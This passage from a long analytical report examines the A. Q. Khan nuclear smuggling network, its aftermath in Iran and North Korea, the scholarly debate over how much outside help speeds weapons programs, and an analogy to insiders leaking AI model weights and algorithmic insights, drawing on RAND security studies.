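This was partly because prosecutors were mostly enforcing trade laws. Someone who had helped Libya towards a bomb faced charges for shipping goods without the right license, and some countries had no law that covered the goods. Malaysia could not charge anyone over the centrifuge parts from the SCOPE factory. It held Tahir, who had placed the order, under a security law that allowed detention without trial, and released him in 2008. It did not pass a proper export control law until 2010.

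Secrecy also hampered the prosecutions. Lerch's first trial, in Mannheim, collapsed in 2006 because the defense had not received some of the evidence. Breivik and Toft think cooperation between the investigating countries suffered because some of them wanted to protect their intelligence sources and methods. The Swiss government refused to let prosecutors pursue the Tinners for spying for the CIA. Governments that had used informants to break up the network had little interest in seeing them tried in public.

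Nobody knows how many traders longer sentences would have deterred, so it is hard to say how much the mild ones mattered. But the network's members had worked for large sums, and most of those convicted were imprisoned for a few years at worst. In 2013, after the last of these trials, Albright, Stricker and Wood were still asking the United States to prosecute smugglers more vigorously (*Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade*).

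### The files

The network's designs were a bigger worry than its people. In its 2008 report on Libya, the IAEA warned that much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic form, which made it easier to use and pass on. The electronic files included centrifuge designs and information on building a weapon.

In June 2008 Arms Control Wonk pointed to an essay by Albright and newspaper reports about an advanced weapon design that investigators had found on the Tinners' computers in Switzerland. The weapon was reportedly smaller than the 1966 Chinese warhead whose plans Libya had bought, and so a better fit for Iran's and North Korea's missiles. The files may have been incomplete, and there is no public evidence that either country received them.

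A month earlier Switzerland's president, Pascal Couchepin, had announced that the government had shredded its file on the Tinners, around 30,000 documents. He said it had done so to keep the papers from terrorists or an unauthorized state. Critics suspected that the real purpose was to hide the family's work for the CIA. Dick Marty, a Swiss senator, asked why the government could not have kept the papers secret instead. The government's stated reason is more convincing for the weapon drawings than for the contracts and letters, which were evidence in a criminal case and no use to a bomb-maker.

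Officials later found duplicates of some of the shredded papers in the Swiss federal prosecutor's own archive. The CIA presumably still had the files it had copied in Marco Tinner's apartment in 2003, and other members of the network had centrifuge designs on CDs. Inspectors can count centrifuges and compare the total with shipping records, but they can't account for digital files this way, because copying a file, whether of centrifuge designs or model weights, leaves the original unchanged and may leave no record. An investigator can therefore certify only that he has destroyed the copies he found.

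The list of customers may be incomplete. In 2011, according to Arms Control Wonk, Pollack named India, Pakistan's main enemy, as the network's fourth customer.

### The new rules

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004, twelve weeks after Khan's confession. Earlier rules had dealt mainly with what governments did, and agreements among exporting countries bound only their members. Resolution 1540 obliges every UN member to outlaw private trade in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and to control exports, goods in transit and their financing. Such controls are no longer optional for a country in Malaysia's position. But each government writes and enforces its own laws, and the resolution sets no penalty for weak laws or poor enforcement.

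The resolution also targets people acting without a government's authority. It would have obliged Pakistan to stop Khan if he was deceiving his superiors, but it would have helped much less if they approved of what he was doing.

Members of the Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in May 2003, promise to use their existing legal powers to stop suspicious cargo, and they practice doing so together. The initiative gave them no new powers. More than 100 states have since endorsed it. The United States has also signed agreements with countries such as Panama and Liberia, where much of the world's shipping is registered, to get permission to board their ships faster. These arrangements help only when somebody knows which ship to stop, as was the case with the BBC China.

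Nine years after the resolution, Albright and colleagues judged that illicit nuclear trade seemed to be getting worse. They listed possible future suppliers with few export controls and "a culture of indifference", and warned that theft by computer had become another way for secret designs to leak. As far as is publicly known, nobody has since offered a customer as complete a package as Libya's. The new rules may be part of the reason, but there have also been few customers. Iran and North Korea, the two recipients that continued their programs, needed a supplier less and less.

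### Iran: from copies to its own machines

Iran called its copy of the P-1 the IR-1 and installed thousands of them. It had once needed the network's advice on its centrifuges, but its engineers went on to develop the IR-2m from the P-2 drawings and then design further models, including the IR-4 and IR-6, that produce several times as much enriched uranium as the IR-1.

Under a 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers, Iran put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage in return for sanctions relief. President Trump left the agreement in 2018, and Iran gradually stopped observing its limits. In February 2021 it ended the IAEA's access to the workshops that made centrifuges, and that April it began enriching uranium to 60 percent. Reaching that level takes nearly all the separative work needed to produce uranium for a weapon.

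On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and on 22 June the United States joined the attacks. The Institute for Science and International Security concluded that they had destroyed or disabled all of the nearly 22,000 centrifuges installed at three sites, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026, starting a longer war. In June 2026 Iran and the United States signed a 14-point memorandum on ending it, and Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) suggested that inspectors would soon return.

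IAEA inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Iran refuses to discuss inspections while President Trump threatens further attacks, and that the Bushehr power plant is the only site the IAEA has inspected since June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

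This leaves the IAEA with figures from before the first attack. It estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, all but 8 kilograms of which it had verified. The stock contained up to about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. Holdren's 25-kilogram weapon contains about 23 kilograms of uranium-235, so the stock, if enriched further, was enough for at most 11 weapons, or slightly fewer after losses. In June 2026 the agency told its board that it could not say where the uranium was, how much was left or how many centrifuges Iran had.

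Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in March 2026 that a significant part of the 60 percent uranium was probably in tunnels at Isfahan. A month earlier, satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic near the entrance. Isfahan also has an enrichment plant that no inspector has ever seen. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA was due to visit the next day, when the bombing started. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying in November that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material.

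Independent estimates of what survived are not far apart:

- INSS (2025), an Israeli research institute, thought Iran had kept at least several hundred centrifuges, including some it had built but not yet installed.
- The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* lists the number of uninstalled machines as an open question.
- Albright called what remains dangerous "remnants" in June 2026, according to Iran International's *Top nuclear expert rejects claim Iran emerged stronger from war* (2026).
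- Unnamed sources told The Jerusalem Post in September 2026 that a sizable number of centrifuges had survived deep underground.

The same sources said that a few hundred IR-6s and a tenth of the enriched uranium might be enough for one bomb. That is plausible in theory, since a tenth of the stock holds slightly more uranium-235 than Holdren's weapon and needs little further enrichment. Iran would still have to dig out the uranium and reconnect the centrifuges without anyone noticing. It would then have to build the weapon, and the strikes destroyed plants for turning uranium into metal and shaping it.

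Estimates of the delay differ more. According to a Reuters report relayed by Middle East Eye, American intelligence estimated that Iran was three to six months from a bomb before June 2025 and nine months to a year afterward, and two months of war in 2026 had not changed that estimate. Albright estimates at least a year, with success much less certain. According to CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program*, Israel's Atomic Energy Commission spoke of "many years" after the 2025 strikes. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Making one bomb from the surviving uranium could take months, while building a new plant with thousands of centrifuges would take far longer.

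Anadolu's *İran'ın İsfahan ve Natanz nükleer sahaları arasında hızla yer altı tesisi* reports that Iran is also building an underground site unusually fast, halfway between Isfahan and a mountain site near Natanz, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. The location doesn't prove what the site is for, because Iran has built many others underground.

### North Korea: a hall with 2,000 centrifuges

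North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in April 2009. In November 2010 it invited Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, to its main nuclear site at Yongbyon and showed him a modern centrifuge hall. His hosts said it held 2,000 centrifuges with a total capacity of 8,000 SWU a year. That is 4 SWU a year per machine, close to the published figure of 5 for a P-2, so the claim was credible. If used for weapons, the hall could have enriched enough uranium for about three bombs every two years.

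The hall had not been there when the inspectors left. Hecker doubted that anyone could have built it from nothing in about a year and a half, and concluded that North Korea had probably practiced at another site first. If Khan sent only the two dozen machines that Musharraf admitted to, North Korea built a centrifuge industry from those samples in roughly a decade.

The program has grown a lot since. In September 2024 state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking between rows of centrifuges, and in June 2025 Grossi reported a new building at Yongbyon that resembled a suspected enrichment plant at Kangson, near the capital. In September 2025 South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, said the North was running centrifuges at four sites and might have as much as 2,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. That would be enough for 80 weapons at 25 kilograms each.

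The minister's estimate is at the high end, and no outsider can check it. At 202 SWU per kilogram, 2,000 kilograms would take about 404,000 SWU. Spread over the 15 years from 2010, that is nearly 27,000 a year, more than three times the capacity of the original hall that Hecker saw. The estimate therefore makes sense only if North Korea has expanded well beyond that hall, as the photographs and new buildings suggest.

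North Korea could also become a seller. In 2013, Albright and colleagues called it a "rogue supplier" that had already shown it was able and willing to provide nuclear technology to customers abroad.

### Can anyone destroy the knowledge?

In Press TV's *Iran says attacks cannot destroy nuclear science* (2026), an official of Iran's atomic energy organization insists that the program will continue despite the attacks on its sites and scientists. Iran would say this even if it were untrue, to discourage further attacks. But INSS, which has no reason to flatter Iran, also found that the country's knowledge and experience of making centrifuges remained intact. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* likewise concludes that Iran can rebuild.

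Israel tried to destroy some of the knowledge by killing the people who had it. Agahi (2026), in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, counts at least 14 nuclear scientists reported killed in June 2025. Israel's ambassador to France argued that losing senior scientists would seriously damage Iran's ability to rebuild. Other experts replied that Iran had more scientists, though replacing the most experienced would take time. Both could be right, since losing a few people matters more for designing a weapon, which few can do, than for running centrifuges, which Iran had trained a large workforce to do. Agahi adds that after the scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh was killed in 2020, Iran's parliament ordered more enrichment and less monitoring.

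But Iran is an imperfect test of whether knowledge alone is enough, because it still has uranium enriched to 60 percent and probably some centrifuges. These are much of the reason the time in the American estimate is so short. A country left with only drawings and engineers would need years to replace what it had lost.

Iraq came closer to that position. After the Gulf War in 1991, it lost its enrichment equipment to bombing and inspectors. Mahdi Obeidi, who had led its centrifuge work, buried documents and parts in his Baghdad garden and didn't hand them to the Americans until 2003. The American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion found that the country's ability to restart nuclear weapons work had steadily decayed since 1991, as staff moved to other jobs and their skills went unused. Sanctions and inspections also held Iraq back.

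The United States has had the same trouble, though no enemy caused it. In the 1980s it made a secret material, code-named Fogbank, for some of its warheads. When it needed more in the 2000s, the old plant was gone, almost all the staff had retired or left, and they had written down little of the process. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2009 that relearning it had delayed the work by at least a year and cost nearly $70 million. This was difficult partly because the original recipe had depended on an impurity whose importance nobody had recognized, so the staff could not have explained it in a manual.

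But the United States did learn to make Fogbank again, as one would expect of a rich country with good records. MacKenzie and Spinardi had gone further in their 1995 article, arguing that if weapon design stopped for long enough, and the designers never trained successors, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense be "uninvented." Anyone who wanted them again would have to repeat much of the work. Neither Iraq nor Fogbank shows that the loss of knowledge would be permanent.

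A team's time out of work is what matters, and Iran never left its engineers idle for long. It completed its first large cascade two months after resuming enrichment in 2006. Under the 2015 agreement it gave up most of its working centrifuges but kept researching newer ones. Less than three years after the United States withdrew from the agreement, Iran was enriching to 60 percent. The bombing since 2025 has damaged buildings far more than it has scattered the people who worked in them.

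Agahi describes how, after the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and its partners paid for civilian research by former Soviet weapons scientists, partly through a center founded in 1992, so that unemployed experts would have less reason to sell what they knew. This probably preserved some skills that would otherwise have faded, but an unemployed expert can find a foreign employer long before losing those skills.

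## The dispute over how much Khan's help mattered

Of Khan's three customers, Iran and North Korea went on to run thousands of centrifuges, while Libya is not known to have enriched any uranium. Some scholars think the network gave these states a capability they could not have built alone. Others think most states could have built simple centrifuges themselves, and that buying from Khan may even have slowed his customers down.

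### The alarm after 2004

Early commentators treated the network as a turning point. Christopher Clary wrote in a 2004 article for the Acronym Institute that if Pakistan's government had known nothing of the sales, then suppliers, nuclear material, enrichment technology and warhead designs would all have escaped state control for the first time in history.

In *Proliferation Rings*, Braun and Chyba (2004) turned this alarm into a theory. Export controls had concentrated on advanced industrial countries and their companies. Khan's network showed that developing countries could sell one another what they lacked, as when North Korea supplied missiles and KRL supplied centrifuges. Braun and Chyba called such groups "proliferation rings" and expected their members to build up their own industries until they no longer needed Western suppliers, which would make export controls pointless. Trade within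 a ring would also make a bomb cheaper and quicker to build, leaving other governments less time to react.

In 2004 the rings were still far from self-sufficient. North Korea had sought enough aluminum tubing in Germany for about 4,000 centrifuges, and Libya's order depended on European engineers. Iran and North Korea later learned to make their own centrifuges, as the theory predicted, but neither is publicly known to have sold them to others. David Albright said that a network like Khan's was hard to organize and therefore rare, at an event described in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Parsing the Hype* (2010).

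In 2005, Albright and Hinderstein made the narrower claim that without the network, Iran would probably not have learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges. Testing that claim requires knowing how states with outside help have fared compared with states that had none.

### What the statistics show

*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) made this comparison for every country from 1945 to 2000. Kroenig expected outside help to let a state skip design work, learn from people who had run the equipment, save money and finish before other governments could stop it. He counted only "sensitive assistance", which meant help with bomb design, large amounts of weapons-grade material, or help building plants to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. He excluded ordinary reactors and scientific exchanges.

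His model estimates how much each factor changes the risk that a state without nuclear weapons will acquire them in a given year. The coefficient for sensitive assistance was 2.093, which converts into a risk ratio as follows:

e^2.093 ≈ 8.1

A state with such help thus had about eight times the risk of a similar state without it, an increase of 711 percent. When Kroenig looked only at the 18 countries with weapons programs, the ratio fell to about 4.4. That effect is still large but very uncertain, since the standard error he reports implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.1 to 17.

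The uncertainty is so wide because few countries have built the bomb. Nine did in those years, and only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive assistance. Kroenig got similar results when he dropped each of the three in turn, but dropping all three would leave no recipient in his data with a bomb.

His findings are also weaker evidence about Khan than they seem. He lists Pakistan as a recipient from 1974, with France and China as its suppliers, but leaves out Khan's theft because the data cover only help from governments. The data do include Khan's customers (Iran, North Korea and Libya), with Pakistan as a supplier. None of them had a nuclear weapon by 2000, so all three count as cases in which help had not led to a bomb.

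The three successes each had a government partner that could send or train people, which Khan's customers mostly lacked. France built Israel's reactor and trained its scientists. The Soviet Union trained Chinese technicians. Kroenig writes that when China supplied enrichment technology to Pakistan in the early 1980s, its technicians stayed until the plant was fully working. So his study is good evidence that a committed government can help another state get the bomb, but much weaker evidence that a black market can.

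Another difficulty is that Kroenig presents Egypt as a country that wanted the bomb but failed because nobody would supply it. Yet his own list includes French help to Egypt with plutonium in 1980, and Albright and Hinderstein write that Egypt is believed to have turned down an offer from Khan's network. If it did, it may not have wanted a bomb very much.

### Kemp's challenge

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, questioned whether states needed a supplier at all. His argument begins long before Khan. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) summarizes an earlier article in which Kemp explained why the Manhattan Project gave up on centrifuges in 1944. The project had left the work to a single laboratory, which never got its machines to run reliably. In the early 1950s, Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist held prisoner in the Soviet Union, and his colleagues solved the problem using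 a few engineering ideas, most of which dated from around 1900.

After his release in 1956, Zippe showed people in Europe and the United States how to build the machine. He spent part of that time at the University of Virginia, where his work was apparently unclassified. The United States began to tighten secrecy only in 1960, after the basic idea had circulated for several years.

Union Carbide, a contractor for the US Atomic Energy Commission, then built its own centrifuges from the Soviet design. Its team of at most 15 people learned to make every part and got a cascade running within 15 months, according to Kemp's research as reported by the National Security Archive (2012). This shows how few people the work requires, but the engineers had a proven design and could draw on American industry, so their success does not show that a state can do without help.

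Kemp took up the wider question in his 2014 article. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he had studied the history of 21 centrifuge programs, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, and examined what the machine requires. He also used formerly secret American and British government studies. He concluded that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge of the 1960s type without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. In a passage quoted by Milan, he wrote that a small plant would need only a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians.

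The totals vary between accounts of his work:

| Account | Programs or countries studied | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Kemp's abstract | 20 countries | "Nearly all states" could do it, with no count |
| Nextgov's *Expert* | 21 programs | 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and technology |
| Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* | 20 states | 13 built enrichment facilities without outside help |

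The difference between 20 and 21 may only mean that one country had two programs. The difference between 14 and 13 probably comes from counting different things, since a country could have succeeded with a small staff and still had some foreign help.

The definition of success matters more. In every account, it means working centrifuges or an enrichment facility, not a bomb. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed the technology independently, but neither went on to build nuclear weapons. Pakistan had a working machine in 1978 but needed about five more years to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. A list of countries that got centrifuges to work therefore shows that the early stage is manageable, but it is weaker evidence of how many could finish a weapons-scale plant in secret.

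The strength of Kemp's argument also depends on the date. He told MIT News that technology had once been a real barrier, but that the barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary industry caught up with the centrifuge, which had barely changed. Khan left the Netherlands in 1975, when the barrier may still have been high for a country like Pakistan, while Iran made its first purchase in 1987. Kemp's argument therefore weakens Albright and Hinderstein's claim about Iran more than it weakens the view that Pakistan needed Khan.

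Kemp wanted governments to pay more attention to why states seek the bomb. Braun and Chyba had also thought that motives would matter more as export controls weakened, but they blamed the weakening on trade between developing countries, while Kemp blamed the spread of ordinary engineering skill. He still wanted to keep the controls, because they make it harder to build high-performance centrifuges and force states to spend time solving problems themselves. Albright's institute, ISIS, defends controls more strongly. It argues that governments that accept illicit nuclear trade as unstoppable indirectly accept that more countries will get the bomb.

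### Can outside help slow a program down?

Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist, went further than Kemp, arguing in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that Khan's help was on balance good for nonproliferation. In his account, whoever acquires a technology still has to put it into production and fit it into a larger program, while other governments try to stop the work.

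He thinks Khan made those later steps harder for Pakistan. Khan had brought home a complicated design that URENCO had already abandoned. The plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and they left out the reasons for the design choices. Pakistan had been planning a simpler centrifuge, and switching to Khan's meant changing the whole enrichment project and importing parts that Pakistani industry could not make, through a network that foreign governments could discover.

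Montgomery supports this with Kemp's estimate that the Pakistani design took six years to complete, while independent programs that chose simpler machines needed two years on average. If these figures are taken at face value, the theft delayed Pakistan by four years.

That figure is hard to accept without knowing which milestone each count ends at. Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, a little over two years after Khan came home. If the two-year average is the time to a first working machine, Pakistan was about as fast as the others. The six years must end at a later stage, such as a design reliable enough for a whole plant, and the comparison is fair only if the other programs had reached that stage too. Each of the simpler machines presumably also did less separative work, so a plant would have needed more of them.

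Montgomery's argument about exposure is more persuasive. Khan's customers all used related designs and needed many of the same parts, so intelligence services that understood one program knew what to look for in the others. Montgomery adds that this knowledge helped sabotage Iran's centrifuges, including through the computer virus Stuxnet. A state that designed its own centrifuge from ordinary materials would have given fewer signs. But the services took about 13 years to recognize Khan as an exporter, and by then Iran had its drawings and list of suppliers.

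Montgomery partly concedes that North Korea is the exception. It chose the better P-2 and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. He points out that its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan did not bring that test forward. But uranium has since given North Korea a way to build more weapons. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent also makes it difficult to call the overall result a success. At most, the evidence shows that Khan's customers made slow progress for a decade or so.

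Another explanation for that slow progress is bad management. Montgomery cites several scholars, including Jacques Hymans, who argued in his 2012 book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* that how a state manages its scientists strongly affects whether it gets the bomb. Montgomery also cites research showing that highly personal dictatorships pursue nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often. Libya, where Gaddafi had dismantled most state institutions, is an obvious example. Kemp agrees. He told MIT News that knowing how to run a research program is the part that remains hard, and he named Libya and possibly Iraq as states held back by their own institutions.

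Pakistan fits the pattern less well, because it succeeded even though its two nuclear organizations fought each other for decades and hardly anyone supervised Khan. The research on dictatorships treats military governments as an exception, and a general ruled Pakistan for most of the years when KRL was building its plant. Perhaps the government did not need to manage its scientists well, as long as it paid them and kept the project going.

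### Comparing the recipients

The four programs look very different side by side. The table counts from the first known transfer of centrifuge designs or machines.

| Recipient | Help began | First enrichment | Years between | First weapon's worth of uranium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 1975 | 1978 | 2–3 | 1983 |
| Iran | 1987 | About 1999, in tests | About 12 | None known at weapon grade; enough for up to 11 weapons at 60 percent by 2025 |
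| North Korea | About 1997, possibly the 1980s | By 2010 | Up to 13, or more | Unknown |
| Libya | 1991 | None known | – | None |

Albright's date of 1983 for Pakistan matches Khan's own claim, in an interview reported by the Federation of American Scientists, that Pakistan had reached 90 percent enrichment by early 1983. Khan also said he had told General Zia in December 1984 that a weapon was ready to detonate at a week's notice. Kroenig gives 1990 as the year when Pakistan first assembled a weapon. These dates refer to different stages, but using 1990 instead of 1983 makes the program look seven years longer.

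The date given for North Korea is only the latest possible one. According to the Belfer Center, North Korea told the UN Security Council in September 2009 that it was beginning to enrich uranium, but it may already have done so at a hidden site.

No one can isolate how much more Khan's presence helped than his drawings alone, because there are only four cases and they differ in so many ways. Pakistan was clearly the fastest of the four and the only one with Khan working in its laboratory, but it also had far more money and staff than Iran did at first, and an enemy that had tested a nuclear device in 1974. North Korea already had plutonium, and Montgomery thinks Libya may have wanted its program partly as a bargaining chip.

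These states also did not receive help at random. Montgomery notes that the governments that look for outside help are often the ones least able to use it. Comparing them with self-reliant states would then make help look less useful than it is. Determination could make help look more useful than it is, because a government desperate for a bomb will both look harder for suppliers and push its own engineers harder, so it might have succeeded without help.

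Kroenig tried to deal with this by matching recipients with countries that had received no help but were similar in income, industry, rivalries, alliances and type of government. The estimated effect rose to more than 1,200 percent. But matching can correct only for what a researcher measures, and no database records how badly a leader wanted the bomb.

South Africa, by contrast, refused to buy. In 1989 Gotthard Lerch, one of Khan's associates, offered it centrifuge designs, but the government thought the price was too high. South Africa could do without the designs because it already had its own enrichment program and considerable expertise. Carrigan calls the country a textbook example of building a weapons program from the ground up, although it had sent many of its scientists to American and European laboratories for training.

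### How many years did Pakistan save?

Most people who have judged the value of the theft, including the Dutch working group and Khan himself, give no number of years.

The most useful figures come from before the theft. In 1964 Union Carbide estimated how long different kinds of country would need to build a small secret plant that could fuel one weapon. The National Security Archive published the results:

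| Type of country | Alone | With knowledge of American work | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial, such as Sweden | 8 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| Intermediate, such as India | About 9 years | About 7 years | About 2 years |
| Non-industrial, such as Pakistan | Not possible | About 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment | – |

These are rough guesses. Four years earlier, the same company had thought that a highly industrialized country would need just five years. Still, the forecast for Pakistan was fairly accurate. The centrifuge project began in early 1975 and produced enough uranium for one weapon in 1983, about eight years later.

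How long Pakistan would have taken without Khan depends on how capable it was. If it was as weak as Union Carbide thought, it could not have built the plant at all. If it had performed like an intermediate country working alone, it would have had enough uranium for a weapon in about 1984, so Khan saved it only a year. Kemp's average for a simple centrifuge is two years. Adding the five years Pakistan actually needed to get from a working machine to enough uranium for a weapon gives 1982, a year earlier than with Khan's design.

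The last calculation probably makes the simple machine look too good, because it assumes that a plant with more centrifuges would have taken no longer to build. It also assumes that Pakistan could match the average of countries that mostly had better industry. But by 1975 Pakistan already had an atomic energy commission and engineers who had trained abroad, so Union Carbide's lowest category looks too pessimistic.

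Khan's list of suppliers may have saved Pakistan more time than his drawings did. Union Carbide expected even intermediate countries to import some equipment, and Pakistan could not make precise parts or the specialized metals. But the list was valuable partly because of the design in those drawings, since a simpler machine would have needed fewer items that only URENCO's suppliers sold.

China's help makes the estimate even less certain, because Pakistan may have received highly enriched uranium from China before KRL had produced enough of its own. Khan's designs don't fully explain the date of Pakistan's first bomb.

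A reasonable guess is that Khan's help saved Pakistan two or three years, the saving Union Carbide estimated for countries with some industry. It could have saved much more if Pakistan would otherwise have stayed with plutonium, because in 1978 France abandoned the reprocessing plant Pakistan needed. In that case, Khan's main contribution was to give Pakistan another route to the bomb when the plutonium route was closing.

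### Where the two sides agree

The evidence from both sides suggests that outside help is most useful to a state that already has engineers, money and an organization able to use it. In Kroenig's model, crossing a basic threshold of steel and electricity production raised the risk of acquiring the bomb about four times as much as sensitive assistance did. Albright and Hinderstein thought Libya could have assembled its plant, but they noted that the network had offered continuing technical help with building and running it. Kemp and Montgomery reach the same view by looking at programs that failed. Khan himself said that the Iranians and Libyans "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how".

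Union Carbide's estimates follow this pattern, with outside knowledge saving highly industrial countries more time than intermediate ones. But the highly industrial countries could have built the plant without help, so for them it only saves time. Help can decide whether a program succeeds only when a state is just short of being able to manage alone, which is roughly where Pakistan was in 1975.

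A state can reach that level without buying anything secret. Carrigan reports that by 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites. In those years the United States was paying Russian weapons scientists to stay in Russia, but few people were watching who came there to learn.

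## AI expertise and model weights: what an insider can pass on

An employee who left an AI company for a covert project could bring a rough counterpart of everything that Khan gave Pakistan or sold to others:

| What Khan provided | AI counterpart | What the recipient would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Finished centrifuges and parts | Model weights | Chips to run the model |
| Drawings and manuals | Algorithmic insights | Chips, data and engineers to train a new model |
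| His own experience with centrifuges | Hands-on research skill | Colleagues, and chips to experiment on |
| A list of nearly 100 suppliers | Contacts for obtaining chips | Money, and companies willing to sell |

The comparison with the Khan network is loosest for model weights. Anyone could copy a centrifuge drawing for almost nothing, but then had to build the machine. Somebody had to make and ship each finished centrifuge, and Libya still took at least three years to test one successfully. Model weights are a computer file, so they are as cheap to copy as a drawing, and every copy works as well as the original.

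### Model weights

The US research organization RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts about how AI companies could protect their weights. It focused on weights because they are the product of everything a company puts into a model, including compute, training data and better algorithms. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million.

Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs and needs only the compute to run the model and the model's architecture, which is the structure that the weights fit into. RAND estimated the cost of the compute at less than half a cent for about 750 words. An expert might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. A company can also monitor its customers and cut them off, but it can't do this to someone running a stolen copy.

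Pakistan needed about eight years after it got Khan's designs to produce enough enriched uranium for one weapon. A project that already had suitable chips could probably start using stolen model weights within weeks.

However, weights may be harder for an insider to take than other secrets. The files for leading models run to terabytes, which makes it easier for a company to notice or block an unauthorized copy. Most employees who use a model also don't need to read its full weights. But many researchers and engineers have to know the architecture, and any of them could leave with it in their heads. RAND therefore thought weights were easier to protect than architecture.

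By 2024 RAND knew of one or perhaps two leaks that had put a leading model permanently beyond its developer's control. It cited press reports about a Meta model that appeared online in March 2023 and about a leak that the head of the French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024. Neither is a confirmed case of a government secretly stealing weights for its own program. RAND's count ends in early 2024, though, and a company that lost a copy later might not have noticed or disclosed the loss.

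### Algorithmic insights

A second RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers the techniques and know-how behind the models. Some improve the original training, while others make a finished model more capable or cheaper to run. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but these insights are spread across code, documents, messages and the memories of its staff.

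Some insights are also very small. A complete training system may take tens of thousands of lines of code, but someone could explain the idea behind the transformer, the design that most language models use, in casual conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect.

They also explain that weights give the recipient one model that is useful at once, while an insight can improve every model the recipient trains afterward. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who had stolen this method before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have made each of their later language models more useful.

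Using an insider's insight requires compute, data and engineers who can apply it. A recipient without them could do little with the insight except sell it to someone better equipped. The same was true of centrifuge designs, which helped Pakistan much more than Libya.

To judge how insights might leak, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, half of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They identified 44 routes of loss and described five levels of security, each of which should stop a stronger attacker:

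| Level | Attacker it should stop | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Organized criminals and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access |
| 4 | Leading states in ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
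| 5 | The most capable states in their most important operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The experts rated routes through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, even amateurs. Employees may reveal too much in a conversation or a conference talk, and former employees keep what they know. The ratings are 20 people's yes-or-no opinions on each route and don't measure how often insights have leaked. But they are consistent with the lax handling of classified reports at FDO, Khan's Dutch employer.

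Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend dividing up information so that few employees know a whole method. FDO did the opposite when it let a metallurgist translate the complete designs of two German centrifuges. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think an ordinary company could probably reach level 3, which covers insiders. Levels 4 and 5 would require isolated buildings, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. These measures would slow research, and companies might not manage them without government help.

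Technical protection works better for weights than for insights. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) had more than 20 experts rank possible security projects. The experts ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important. Their top ten also included a tamper-proof hardware module for weights, but no such device can stop a researcher from remembering how a method works. Some of the authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security products and services, so they have an interest in more spending on AI security.

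### What a lead in algorithms is worth

For language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Over a year that is:

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues round this to a threefold gain. If the rate holds, insights that are *t* years ahead multiply the value of the recipient's compute by 3^*t*:

| Lead in algorithms | Equivalent increase in compute |
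|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times |
| 1 year | 3 times |
| 2 years | 9 times |

With insights two years ahead, a project with 10,000 chips could train a model that would otherwise take it 90,000.

This estimate is generous. It assumes that the trend has continued since 2023 and that the savings are as large on the recipient's chips as on the original developer's. It also assumes that the recipient gets everything the leaders learned in those two years, though one insider would rarely know that much. Finally, it assumes that the recipient would have discovered none of it alone and has staff who can apply it.

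Stolen insights multiply only the compute a project already has, so a project without chips gains nothing from them. The leading companies increase their training compute about fivefold a year, and better algorithms triple what they get from that compute, for a 15-fold gain each year. A thief who obtained two years of algorithmic progress but no additional chips would gain a factor of nine, which the leaders achieve in about ten months.

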